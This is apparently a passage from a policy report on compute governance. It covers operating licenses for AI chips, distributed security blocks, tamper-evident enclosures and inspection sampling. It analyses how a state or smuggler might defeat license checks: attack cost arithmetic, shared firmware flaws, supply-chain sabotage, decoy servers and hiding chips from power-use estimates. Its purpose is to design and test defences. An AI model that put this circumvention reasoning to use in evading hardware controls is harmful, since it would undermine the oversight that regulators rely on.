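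An attacker's chances improve with time because a chip's circuits stay the same after it is sold. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips already delivered, as Baker and colleagues point out, and they can repair a firmware flaw only if the owner installs the update. A state could start developing an attack while it was still receiving licenses, then obey every rule and keep the working attack in reserve for years. The scheme would appear to be working until the authority refused to renew and the state used the attack.

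Once the state has bypassed the license check, it no longer needs licenses, so it has little reason to hide what it has done. Other governments could still impose sanctions or stop selling it new chips, but neither response depends on operating licenses.

Finally, the state may not have to defeat the finished chip at all, if it can interfere with the design or manufacture.

No public test has shown whether a state could break the license check, because nobody has publicly shown a working one on an AI chip. But several researchers who favor this kind of hardware also doubt that it would hold. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. CNAS wrote in a December 2024 working paper that existing mechanisms "must be significantly hardened" against such attackers.

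Most of the hardware that might do better has not been built yet. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked a tamper-resistant module for guarding AI models eighth among the most important priorities in AI security. The module would do a different job from a license check but face the same kind of attacker.

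### How comparable locks have held

The Secure Enclave, the component that guards keys and checks software on iPhones, has the best record. CNAS calls it highly reliable. Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up in recent years but thinks this is weak evidence about AI chips, because breaking an export-control regime would be worth far more than unlocking a phone, so attackers would spend more on it. Most iPhone owners also want the Secure Enclave to work because it protects them from thieves, while an operating license offers the chip's owner no such protection.

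Intel's SGX is a closer comparison because it is a trusted execution environment, so the attacker may be the machine's own operator. Ansari describes its history as cautionary because researchers have repeatedly found serious weaknesses in it. Some exposed secrets inside the protected area, which matters less for a license check that needs only a public key. Others disturbed the calculations inside it, which a license check would also have to resist.

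Small, sealed computers that guard secret keys have done better. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. They know of no public break of any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM model. But they can't say how well the devices would resist a state, partly because the makers publish little about the defenses. An AI chip is also harder to seal than these devices because it gives off much more heat.

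Nvidia set a precedent for this kind of restriction in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on its chips. The TechPowerUp forum thread *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* is about a threat to publish the company's driver code and firmware, along with a way around the limiter. The threat is weak evidence of how hard the limiter was to bypass, but it suggests that attackers may target a manufacturer's files instead of its chips, and that every owner could then download what they obtain.

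The public record can make locks look either stronger or weaker than they are. Academic researchers publish their successes, but a state that had broken a lock would have good reason to keep quiet, so some locks with no published breaks may already have failed. However, a researcher can publish after defeating a single device once, whereas an owner who wants to train a large AI model without licenses has to defeat thousands of chips and keep them working.

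### Whether attacks work on thousands of chips

The main counterargument is that an attacker would need to defeat thousands of chips. Ansari writes that laboratory attacks "do not scale," because altering or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a highly capable state. In 2024, Petrie made the milder point that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably.

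There is something to this. Someone who wants to steal an AI model may need to break into only one device, as Petrie and Aarne observe, whereas someone evading licenses may need to alter thousands or millions. A licensing scheme can therefore survive the loss of a few chips. But whether an attack scales depends on how its cost divides into two parts. The attacker pays a one-time cost, *F*, to study the chip, find a weakness and build the tools. It then pays a cost, *c*, for each chip it unlocks. For *N* chips:

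cost per unlocked chip = *F* ÷ *N* + *c*

The table uses illustrative figures of $50 million for *F* and $2,000 for *c*. The last column is for an attacker who finds a flaw that all the chips share and can exploit it with software, which brings *c* close to zero.

| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip if *c* is $2,000 | Cost per chip if *c* is close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $102,000 | $100,000 |
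| 10,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,500 | $500 |

A high one-time cost protects against small attackers but hardly at all against large ones, who can spread it over more chips. If unlocking a chip makes it worth $25,000 more to its owner, the attack pays once the number of chips exceeds a certain minimum:

*F* ÷ (value of unlocking − *c*) = $50 million ÷ $23,000 ≈ 2,200 chips

The smuggler in the Malaysian case had 2,400. If *c* were above $25,000, the attack would lose money at any scale. The claim that physical attacks don't scale therefore depends on *c* being high, and expensive laboratory equipment alone doesn't make it high.

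Rohlf reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He argues that the cost of an attack should at least rise in proportion to the number of chips, for instance because each chip has its own key that the attacker must extract separately. A bug in shared firmware would defeat that aim, because an attacker who found it could bypass the license check on every chip running that firmware.

The one-time effort of finding a flaw may also be falling, since Gekker and colleagues warn that AI is making it easier for attackers to find vulnerabilities. AI can also help defenders audit code, but they benefit most from finding a flaw before the chips are sold, whereas an attacker can benefit from finding one as long as the chips remain useful.

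#### Failed attempts and time

Besides labor, the cost per chip depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes, according to Petrie and Aarne. The success rate matters a great deal and affects smugglers and states differently.

If half of all attempts ruin the chip, a smuggler pays $4,000 for two attempts and loses a $25,000 chip for every chip unlocked. That total of $29,000, before any share of the one-time cost, is more than unlocking a chip is worth, so an unreliable attack is of little use to a smuggler.

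Suppose a state already has 100,000 chips and the authority has just stopped renewing their licenses. The chips are useless to the state unless it unlocks them, so it loses nothing more if it ruins some in the attempt. Although the same lock deters the smuggler, the state ends up with 50,000 working chips at about $5,000 each, including the one-time cost.

The time an attack takes is a more promising obstacle. If a laboratory has 100 workstations and each can unlock one chip a day, 100,000 chips will take 1,000 days, or almost three years. By then the state's rivals would have newer chips. But if each chip takes an hour and the workstations run 20 hours a day, the laboratory finishes in 50 days. A firmware license might therefore delay a state by weeks or by years, and nobody can say which without knowing how the attack would work. A software flaw could cut the delay to days.

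Rohlf warns that the scheme offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has the license check, because an attacker will take the easiest route to the computation it wants. If a state can make its own chips or buy older ones that lack the check, a stronger check may only change where the state gets its chips.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's September 2025 design aims to make the license check harder to defeat on each chip. The firmware version checks the license in one place, so an attacker has to defeat only that check. The new design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, and each block checks its own license and keeps its own allowance. The software that carries requests and licenses between the blocks and the outside world needs no special protection.

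Each block also does a small job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data. When the block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker can't simply remove the block, because the chip still needs that job done. Petrie proposes placing the transistors that do the job right next to those that check the license, so that altering one set risks damaging the other.

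The only key in the main version of the block is the authority's public key, which is fixed in the circuit, so an attacker has no secret to extract.

In most computer security, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past every one without breaking the chip. If the chance of getting past one block safely is *r*, and the blocks are independent, the chance of getting past all *n* is:

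*r*<sup>n</sup>

With 10,000 blocks per chip, an attacker with a 99.9% chance of success on each block would unlock about one chip in 22,000. At 99.99%, the attacker would unlock 37% of them. Even if the attack never failed, a machine taking one minute per block would need about a week for each chip, and 100 machines would take almost two years to unlock 10,000 chips.

#### Flaws that the blocks share

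These figures depend on the blocks being independent, but 10,000 copies of one circuit would share any logical flaw, and an attacker who found it in one could exploit it in the rest with almost no extra work. This is another reason to use several signature methods on each chip, and Petrie also recommends mixing block designs and layouts.

One variant uses no cryptography, so it would survive even if someone broke every signature method. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. The block asks for 50 of them, chosen at random, and accepts a license only if it contains the right ones. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most half of the secret:

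100 licenses × 50 bits = 5,000 bits

An owner who had saved every license would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25. There are 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possible answers. If the block takes a second to check each one, trying them all takes about a year, and a correct answer gives the owner only a one-month license.

The drawback of this variant is that it puts secrets back on the chip. Petrie would give every block a different secret, so that an attacker who extracted one would still have thousands left to extract.

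It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker has to defeat. Petrie writes in the introduction that it is every one, but later says a majority. The difference could be important because a chip can often work with some of its parts switched off, as Nvidia's repairs to faulty memory show. If an owner could steer work around the locked parts of a chip, unlocking 60% of the blocks might give about 60% of the performance, and the odds calculated above would no longer apply. Petrie's proposed audit of the layout would have to rule this out.

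#### Whether the blocks are large enough

The blocks would take up very little space. Petrie estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors for each, and the H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This treats a share of the transistors as a share of the area, which is only roughly right, but a moderate error would hardly matter.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. The circuit that checks the signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. That leaves 4,000 for the random number generator, the allowance counter, the block's useful job and any defenses against interference. According to Ansari, makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such defenses require space, power and design effort.

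Part of this objection doesn't apply to Petrie's main design, a block that stores only a public key. Many smartcard defenses stop an attacker from working out the card's secret key by measuring its power use, and only the variants of the block that store secrets need them. The rest of the objection holds, because every block needs some way to detect or withstand interference with its calculations.

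More space would fix that. If each block were ten times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the chip and 1,000 would take up 0.5%. For a related system, Petrie and Aarne guess that extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, or at 5% if regulations require the hardware. Chipmakers might therefore be reluctant to include 10,000 large blocks. A thousand would be affordable, but an attacker who succeeded 99.9% of the time at each block would unlock 37% of chips, compared with one in 22,000 if there were 10,000 blocks. The choice between a few strong blocks and many weak ones remains open, and nobody has published a test of either.

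#### A billion-dollar project and a state

Petrie intends the blocks to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. The main attacker he has in mind is a secret private project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a separate and more ambitious case.

The arithmetic supports the more modest aim. A private project that spent $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips would pay $100,000 for each, four times the $25,000 assumed above. Even if unlocking each chip added nothing to the $1 billion, the project would have to unlock more than 40,000 chips to come out ahead, and hide them all. A state that spent the same amount to unlock a million chips would pay only $1,000 for each.

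The state also has advantages besides money. Petrie notes that it may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography and may already have the staff and tools for sophisticated physical attacks. It could also try to steal the authority's signing keys, which would make the blocks irrelevant.

Against a state, the blocks have a good chance of delaying the attack and making each chip more expensive to break, provided they don't all share a flaw. This would be a real improvement on a firmware license, but the blocks have not been built, and they could protect only future chips.

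### Tampering before the chip is delivered

All of these calculations assume that the attacker starts with an uncompromised chip. When the attacker is a state, Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat than laboratory work. Someone who inserts a hidden weakness during design, manufacture or packaging puts it into every chip in the production run. The attacker pays a high one-time cost and almost nothing per chip after that.

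Most leading chip firms are in countries allied with the United States, which makes this harder for a rival state but doesn't rule it out. A modern chip contains many circuits that the chipmaker bought from other companies. Petrie counts this as an advantage because it makes adding security blocks routine. But it also means a state could target a small supplier instead of Nvidia or TSMC.

Under an international agreement, the state might not need to break into the chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that countries subject to the rules may help design or make the hardware that enforces them. Their engineers could introduce a subtle weakness in a part too complex to prove correct mathematically, and Petrie and Aarne think it may be very difficult to guard against this with confidence. Foreign participation would help calm fears of a hidden kill switch, but it avoids the risk of sabotage only if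 foreign experts inspect the design without contributing to it.

Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state might use the enforcement hardware to sabotage a rival's chips, either by shutting them down on a signal or by introducing occasional errors that are hard to trace. They compare the second method to Stuxnet, the malicious software used covertly against Iran's nuclear program. A circuit designed to stop the chip would be a convenient place to hide a weakness that allows such sabotage.

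A simpler way around the license check is to divert chips before they have it. Building the check into the main chip prevents this, because the factory makes the check and the rest of the circuit together. If the check relied on a separate security component added later, chips could be diverted before it was installed.

Petrie's proposal to image a sample of finished chips suits a weakness that is in every chip, since any sample will contain it. But the weakness would be hard to recognize among 80 billion transistors, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design files as an open research problem. Even a perfect comparison would find only changes made after the design was approved, because a weakness in the approved design would be in both the chip and the files.

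Auditors can examine a security block, a circuit of 40,000 transistors, far more thoroughly than a whole AI chip. Using blocks from several independent suppliers would also help protect against hidden weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for their own system, in which processors from different manufacturers would check one another's results. If one supplier's blocks had a hidden weakness, the others would still require a license. But every block does a job the chip needs, so a single dishonest supplier could still stop the chip from working.

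## Tamper-evident hardware and inspections

A state with enough time and money can probably break the license check on chips it owns. A more modest aim is to make sure other governments find out, which Ansari considers the right standard for states. The hardware doesn't have to survive every attack, as long as attacks leave evidence for inspectors to find.

### What each kind of protection does

Tamper-resistant hardware makes physical interference more expensive than some attackers can afford. Tamper-evident hardware may let an attacker in, but the attack leaves marks that an inspector can find. Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference as it happens and erases its keys or disables the chip. A single enclosure can combine all three.

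| Protection | What happens in an attack | Whom it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | The attacker needs more time, skill or money | Attackers who can't afford it | A high cost for every chip attacked |
| Tamper-evident | The attack leaves a mark | Covert attackers, who fear discovery | Inspectors who get to see the chip |
| Tamper-responsive | The chip loses its keys or stops working | Open attackers too, if the response is fast enough | Sensors that never lose power |

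The company in the earlier example, with $100 million to gain and $2 billion to lose, should give up once its chance of being caught exceeds 5%. Tamper evidence and occasional inspections could plausibly raise the chance above that level. If an attacker acts openly, other governments only learn from the evidence that the agreement no longer holds, and they must then decide how to respond.

Petrie and Aarne therefore think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify how an owner has used its chips so far. For promises about future use, they want a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner could otherwise break in once it no longer wanted to keep its promise. An operating license restricts future use, so tamper evidence alone can't enforce it against an owner who doesn't try to hide the tampering.

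An owner who no longer admits inspectors also has more time to attack the chips. According to a talk description from the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), tamper-evident enclosures have limits against attackers with unlimited time, who can eventually image a chip and extract its secrets.

### Detecting a break-in

The simplest device is a seal, which is a tag or wire across a joint that anyone opening the case must break. The inspector records the seal's unique pattern and checks it at the next visit, in case the owner has replaced a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne expect that seals and round-the-clock cameras, both used in nuclear monitoring, would be fairly simple to adapt. Data centers typically already have such cameras. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but it would probably be difficult to do so unnoticed on a large share of a data center's chips.

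An enclosure can also contain sensors that detect tampering. In one common design, a thin conducting track zigzags across the inside of the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or disturbs the track changes the reading. An attacker might instead use a laser or a sudden change in voltage, so designers can add sensors for these, as well as for radiation and rapid temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting many sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one.

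A mesh of this kind needs power at all times. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids this by deriving a secret key from the enclosure itself. Every enclosure leaves the factory slightly different, for example in the electrical properties of its mesh. At each start-up, the PUF measures these differences and the chip calculates the key from them. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements change and the chip calculates the wrong key. It then can't sign reports or decrypt its data, even if the break-in happened while the power was off.

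Calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. Active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a PUF works best alongside them. The key also has to pass through the chip's circuits whenever the chip uses it, and an attacker with the right equipment might read it there. Petrie and Aarne propose arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

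*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a metal case with antennas inside it that monitor the interior using radio waves. The waves reflect off everything in the case, and the reflections form a fingerprint that changes if a foreign object enters. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed this work in April 2025, tests of the prototype had used only metal probes, so it was unclear how well it would detect a glass or plastic tool.

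None of these methods looks strong enough to use alone. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards, access controls and inspections, and doesn't rely on seals or PUFs alone. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that extra layers favor the inspector, because an attacker who must stay hidden fails if any layer catches them once. If a seal, a camera and a radio sensor each had an independent 50% chance of revealing an attack, the attacker would escape all three only one time in eight.

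### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

Erasing a chip's keys in response to tampering protects secrets, but it does much less to enforce an operating license, because checking a license involves no secret. An attacker who has removed the license check can still run the chip without any private key, though inspectors might notice that it can no longer sign reports.

One way around this is to use the key from the PUF to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Opening the enclosure would then make the firmware unreadable. But an attacker who obtained one readable copy could use it on every chip, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

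The alternative is to destroy part of the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

- Capacitors store a charge during normal operation and release it into critical circuits, which burns them out. Manufacturers could add these to existing chip designs.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them across a chip that works only while they stay open. This is highly effective but has to be part of the chip from the start.
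- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could sit on the chip's surface until a small electrical pulse ignites it. This is the most experimental method.

A buyer who already fears a kill switch will not want a chip that can destroy itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes keeping the tamper sensors and the destruction mechanism entirely separate from the rest of the system, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The buyer's experts would still want to inspect that separation themselves.

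### The flexHEG proposal

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is the most developed plan for combining these methods with rules about AI. It puts the AI chip and a much smaller "guarantee processor" inside one secure enclosure. The guarantee processor observes the AI chip's work and checks it against a set of rules. It can then sign a statement that the work complied, so the owner can prove compliance without showing anyone the model.

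In the stronger version, data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor can block forbidden work as well as report it. It also encrypts data so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other chips would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Ansari considers the total performance loss from passing all data through such a processor an open question.

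FlexHEG could also use operating licenses to enforce rule updates. Each license could state the oldest version of the rules that the authority still accepts, and a guarantee processor with an older version would stop the AI chip. An owner could then ignore a new rule only until the current license expired.

A single enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of security blocks spread across a chip, because designers can concentrate their defenses on one boundary. But an attacker who gets through that boundary defeats the whole system and gains every AI chip inside.

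Petrie and Aarne thought a team with $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version. They expected a basic tamper-evident enclosure to take one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work to adapt existing methods. An enclosure that could stop an open attack by a state might need a separate project, perhaps within a government with access to classified research.

Few results have been published since then. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an AI chip's power use, but this tests the monitoring, not the enclosure. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had built the full flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks. At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring notice, jonathan h says the company's product prevents even nanometer-scale changes to a chip, but this is the company's own description,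 not a test result. Gekker and colleagues expect their tamper-resistant module for guarding AI models to be several years from production.

### How an inspection would work

Tamper evidence is useful only if someone looks for it. A basic inspection of a data center would have five steps:

1. The authority keeps a registry of every chip, with its identity number, owner and approved location.
2. Inspectors choose chips from the registry at random.
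3. At the site, they confirm that each chip is the one in the registry.
4. They examine its seals and enclosure, and read any record its tamper sensors have kept.
5. They investigate missing, altered or doubtful chips, and the authority decides whether to keep renewing the owner's licenses.

Export officials don't yet have the necessary registry. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the Bureau of Industry and Security has shipment records, but these don't show which chips are at a site today. Operating licenses would largely fix this, because owners would have to submit their chips' identity numbers to get them.

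Inspectors need to draw the sample from the registry, because a sample drawn from the racks the owner shows them would miss any chip that has left the building. They should also announce their choices as late as possible. With a week's notice, an owner could replace the seals on the chosen chips or move genuine chips into place.

#### Checking that the chip is genuine

A 2026 US indictment illustrates why the identity check matters. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

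Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment works. They suggest using serial numbers for a quick first check, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity by attestation, which a non-working decoy with a convincing label could not do.

A skilled attacker might still extract a chip's private key and put it in another device, which would then pass as the original. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying a chip by the physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, the method correctly identified up to 100% of previously measured chips. It was designed for checking where chips are, but inspectors could use it too. A matching fingerprint would confirm the chip's identity but wouldn't prove that nobody had altered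 it.

For a closer examination, inspectors could use methods from Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft security rules call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware before use and periodically afterward. Cutting a chip open reveals more but destroys it.

#### Inspecting from a distance

Inspectors' travel is expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest sometimes bringing the chip to the inspector. The authority would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time. Embassy and consulate staff would need secure storage and training to recognize a replica or a switched serial number. Owners guarding valuable models might also refuse to let their hardware leave the site.

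Live video is cheaper still, but AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time. To counter this, an inspector can ask staff to do unexpected things, such as open a particular server or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that permanent cameras sign their footage and that each be placed in view of another, which would record anyone who covered it. Video can confirm that a server is in its rack, but it is a poor way to spot a tiny hole in an enclosure.

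### How many chips to check

Suppose that an owner has altered a share *p* of its chips and inspectors check *n* chips at random. If they recognize every altered chip they examine:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only 0.1% are altered, they need about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so 300 checks would work almost as well for a million chips as for 100,000. If inspectors recognize only half of the altered chips they examine, they need twice as many checks.

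The table applies this to a site with 100,000 chips. Its last column shows how long the altered chips alone would take to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the earlier example.

| Altered chips | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks if inspectors recognize half | Time to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,900 | 37 | 75 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 8 years |
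| 100 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 79 years |

A regulator mainly worried about very large training runs can therefore manage with a few dozen careful examinations, which makes even destructive tests affordable. At $25,000 a chip, cutting open 37 chips costs $925,000, compared with $75 million for 3,000.

Deterrence may take fewer checks than reliable detection. A chance of discovery above 5% would deter the company in the earlier example, and six checks provide that if 1% of its chips are altered. The chance needed to deter a state is much harder to estimate, because nobody can reliably quantify the harm it would suffer if caught.

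Doubling the sample works only if inspectors miss altered chips more or less at random. If the attacker's method leaves no mark that inspectors know to look for, they will miss every altered chip, however many they check. This is a good reason to use several kinds of examination and keep some of them secret.

Inspectors can also mistake a sound chip for an altered one. If they do this with one sound chip in 1,000, checking 300 sound chips has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and checking 3,000 will produce about three on average. Inspectors should therefore examine a suspect chip again using a different method before anyone accuses its owner.

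#### Chips that the owner says are broken

The sample is reliable only if the owner can't choose which chips to leave out. An owner could alter some chips, report them as broken and run them elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, so a few hundred missing chips might not look suspicious.

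In a year, 450 chips could perform about 6% of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That loss is tolerable at first, but it grows if the owner repeats the trick every year. Inspectors can prevent most of it by requiring owners to hand over broken chips, or at least keep them for examination.

### Heat, repairs and batteries

AI chips are hard to seal because their heat has to escape through the enclosure. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A protective layer between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, it needs openings for air or liquid, and someone could insert a tool through them.

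Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the cooling air through metal foam, which blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer heat to a second loop outside without any liquid crossing the wall. These are design ideas, and the added parts would have to work for years in a busy data center.

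Repairs create a harder choice. For security, nobody should open an enclosure after the factory has closed it, but the more chips it contains, the sooner one of them will fail. Nvidia sells racks of 72 AI chips that work closely together. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, and assuming that chips fail independently:

| Chips in one enclosure | Chance that at least one needs replacing within five years |
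|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 72 | 80% |

Large enclosures are probably faster to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the group keeps working after a few failures. Spares suit a rack in which all the chips connect through central switches. They are harder to use when data travels between neighboring chips in a grid, because a failed chip leaves a gap in the grid. If technicians have to open an enclosure, inspectors need to attend or reseal it afterward. Otherwise, an attacker could disguise tampering as maintenance.

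Active sensors need battery power while the chip is being shipped and stored, which may take months. The designer has to decide in advance whether a chip whose battery runs out should be destroyed, even if the customer is honest, or left unprotected. A PUF makes this choice easier because it can reveal a break-in after the power returns. The authority could also withhold a chip's first license until someone has checked its enclosure on arrival.

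Security standards offer limited help. Gekker and colleagues note that FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that guard keys, was not explicitly designed to resist state-backed attackers. A top rating is therefore useful evidence that a device can resist ordinary criminals, but weaker evidence that it can resist a government laboratory. Most certified devices also have much simpler circuits than an AI chip.

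### False alarms

A tamper sensor can react to vibration, a faulty connection or its own aging. One false alarm per 1,000 chip-years would be an impressive record for a single chip, but a large site has many chips:

100,000 chips ÷ 1,000 chip-years per alarm = 100 alarms a year, or about two a week

If each of the 100 alarms a year destroyed one $25,000 chip, the owner would lose $2.5 million a year. This is 0.1% of what the chips cost, and less than the owner would lose to ordinary failures. But if each alarm destroyed all 72 chips in a shared enclosure, the owner would lose 7,200 chips a year, worth $180 million. An alarm in the middle of a large training run could also interrupt work on thousands of other chips.

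False alarms can also hide real attacks. If a site normally has 100 false alarms a year, the total will often vary by ten through chance alone, so 110 alarms wouldn't prove that ten were real attacks. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, and at two a week they might stop taking the alarms seriously.

A milder response does less harm when an alarm is false. Petrie and Aarne describe a system in which each chip regularly signals that all is well, and staff can investigate any chip that misses a signal. An authority could also let a chip with an alarm finish its current license and require an examination before issuing the next. This would suit an honest owner, but an attacker who doesn't need to hide could use the delay to finish breaking in. The response that best resists a state therefore also does the most harm when an alarm is false.

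### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies nuclear agreements in much the same way. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material at its sites, and use seals, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Nuclear material and AI chips can both be used for peaceful or dangerous purposes, can be counted, and come from a small number of suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, similarly combines inspectors with tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips.

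The comparison is weaker for finding what a country has not declared. Ansari points out that radioactive material gives off signals that border detectors can pick up, while AI chips do not. Random checks don't solve this problem, because inspectors draw their sample from the registry. Finding no altered chips in a sample of 3,000 is strong evidence that few registered chips have been altered, but it can't reveal a hidden data center.

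The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. A chip agreement would need equally broad information, including purchase records, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.

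Electricity use can help reveal some hidden chips at known sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data center's actual power use with the amount expected from its declared chips. Adding 7,900 hidden chips to a site with 100,000 similar ones would raise the chips' total power use by about 8%. An estimate accurate to within 5% would reveal them if all the chips were working equally hard. It would miss 4,000 hidden chips, which could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two years. The owner could also hide more chips by running the declared ones less.

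Access is another weak point, because a government can refuse to admit inspectors or expel them. With AI, it would have a credible security reason to do so, since a visitor might steal a model or learn how to attack the site. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. If the remaining checks couldn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. This is much easier than verifying what a running chip is computing, but inspectors would still need the government's permission to enter.

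An inspection may detect tampering too late to stop the owner from training a model. If inspectors came once a month and the owner already had a fast way to unlock its chips, it could start the 29-day training run from the earlier example after one visit and finish before the next. The damaged enclosures would prove the tampering, and other governments could respond with sanctions. But a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, so confiscating the chips would not take it away.

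## Bringing licenses into force: law, chips already sold and industry

A government that wanted to require operating licenses would first need a law allowing inspectors to enter data centers and an authority to withhold licenses. It would then set a technical standard, have outsiders test the firmware, and have manufacturers install it on new chips. It would leave chips already sold until last, because updating them depends on their owners.

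### From a law to the first licensed chip

The law would have to define which chips need licenses, who issues them, on what grounds the issuer can refuse, and how an owner can appeal. Petrie points out that a firmware license and a later hardware version need the same legal rules and approval process, so legislators would have to set these up only once. A law that covered only exports could deal with smuggling, but it couldn't enforce a compute cap on domestic developers.

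The technical standard would fix what the license file contains and what the meter counts. Petrie recommends one file format for both versions, which would let owners move from firmware licenses to sturdier chips without changing how they apply for licenses.

Outside testing has to come before release, because owners can keep running a flawed version for as long as their chips accept it. Petrie suggests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, could run the program that rewards people for reporting flaws, as it ran a $20 million AI cybersecurity contest. He also suggests loosening export controls for the chipmaker if nobody finds a serious flaw. That reward could backfire, because the chipmaker would then prefer a short test with few testers. The regulator should therefore choose the testers and decide how long the test lasts.

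Licensing is easier to introduce on new chips than on chips already sold, because new chips leave the factory with the licensing firmware, so buyers never have one that runs without a license.

### Why owners of sold chips can refuse

An owner who does nothing soon runs out of allowance on a new chip, but can keep using a chip already sold because its old firmware doesn't require a license. Installing the update would create a new way to lose the use of that chip and give the owner nothing in return.

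Petrie's first choice is a law that compels owners to update, if a government can pass one. This could work fairly well at home. Large companies own most AI chips, so the regulator would have few owners to pursue, and attestation would show which had complied. Enforcing the law abroad would require the local government's help.

Where compulsion isn't possible, Petrie proposes making the update a condition of keeping the chip's warranty. This is a weak incentive. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, as at the supercomputing center mentioned earlier, and a chip costs $25,000, the right to a free replacement is worth little:

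0.0045 × $25,000 ≈ $113 per chip per year

Future purchases give a regulator much more leverage. Petrie suggests that owners who refuse the update could lose their "presumption of approval", under which the Bureau of Industry and Security approves an export unless it finds a reason not to. A cloud company planning to buy another 100,000 chips would put $2.5 billion of orders at risk by refusing. A chipmaker could also, without any new law, refuse to sell more chips to owners who hadn't updated their old ones.

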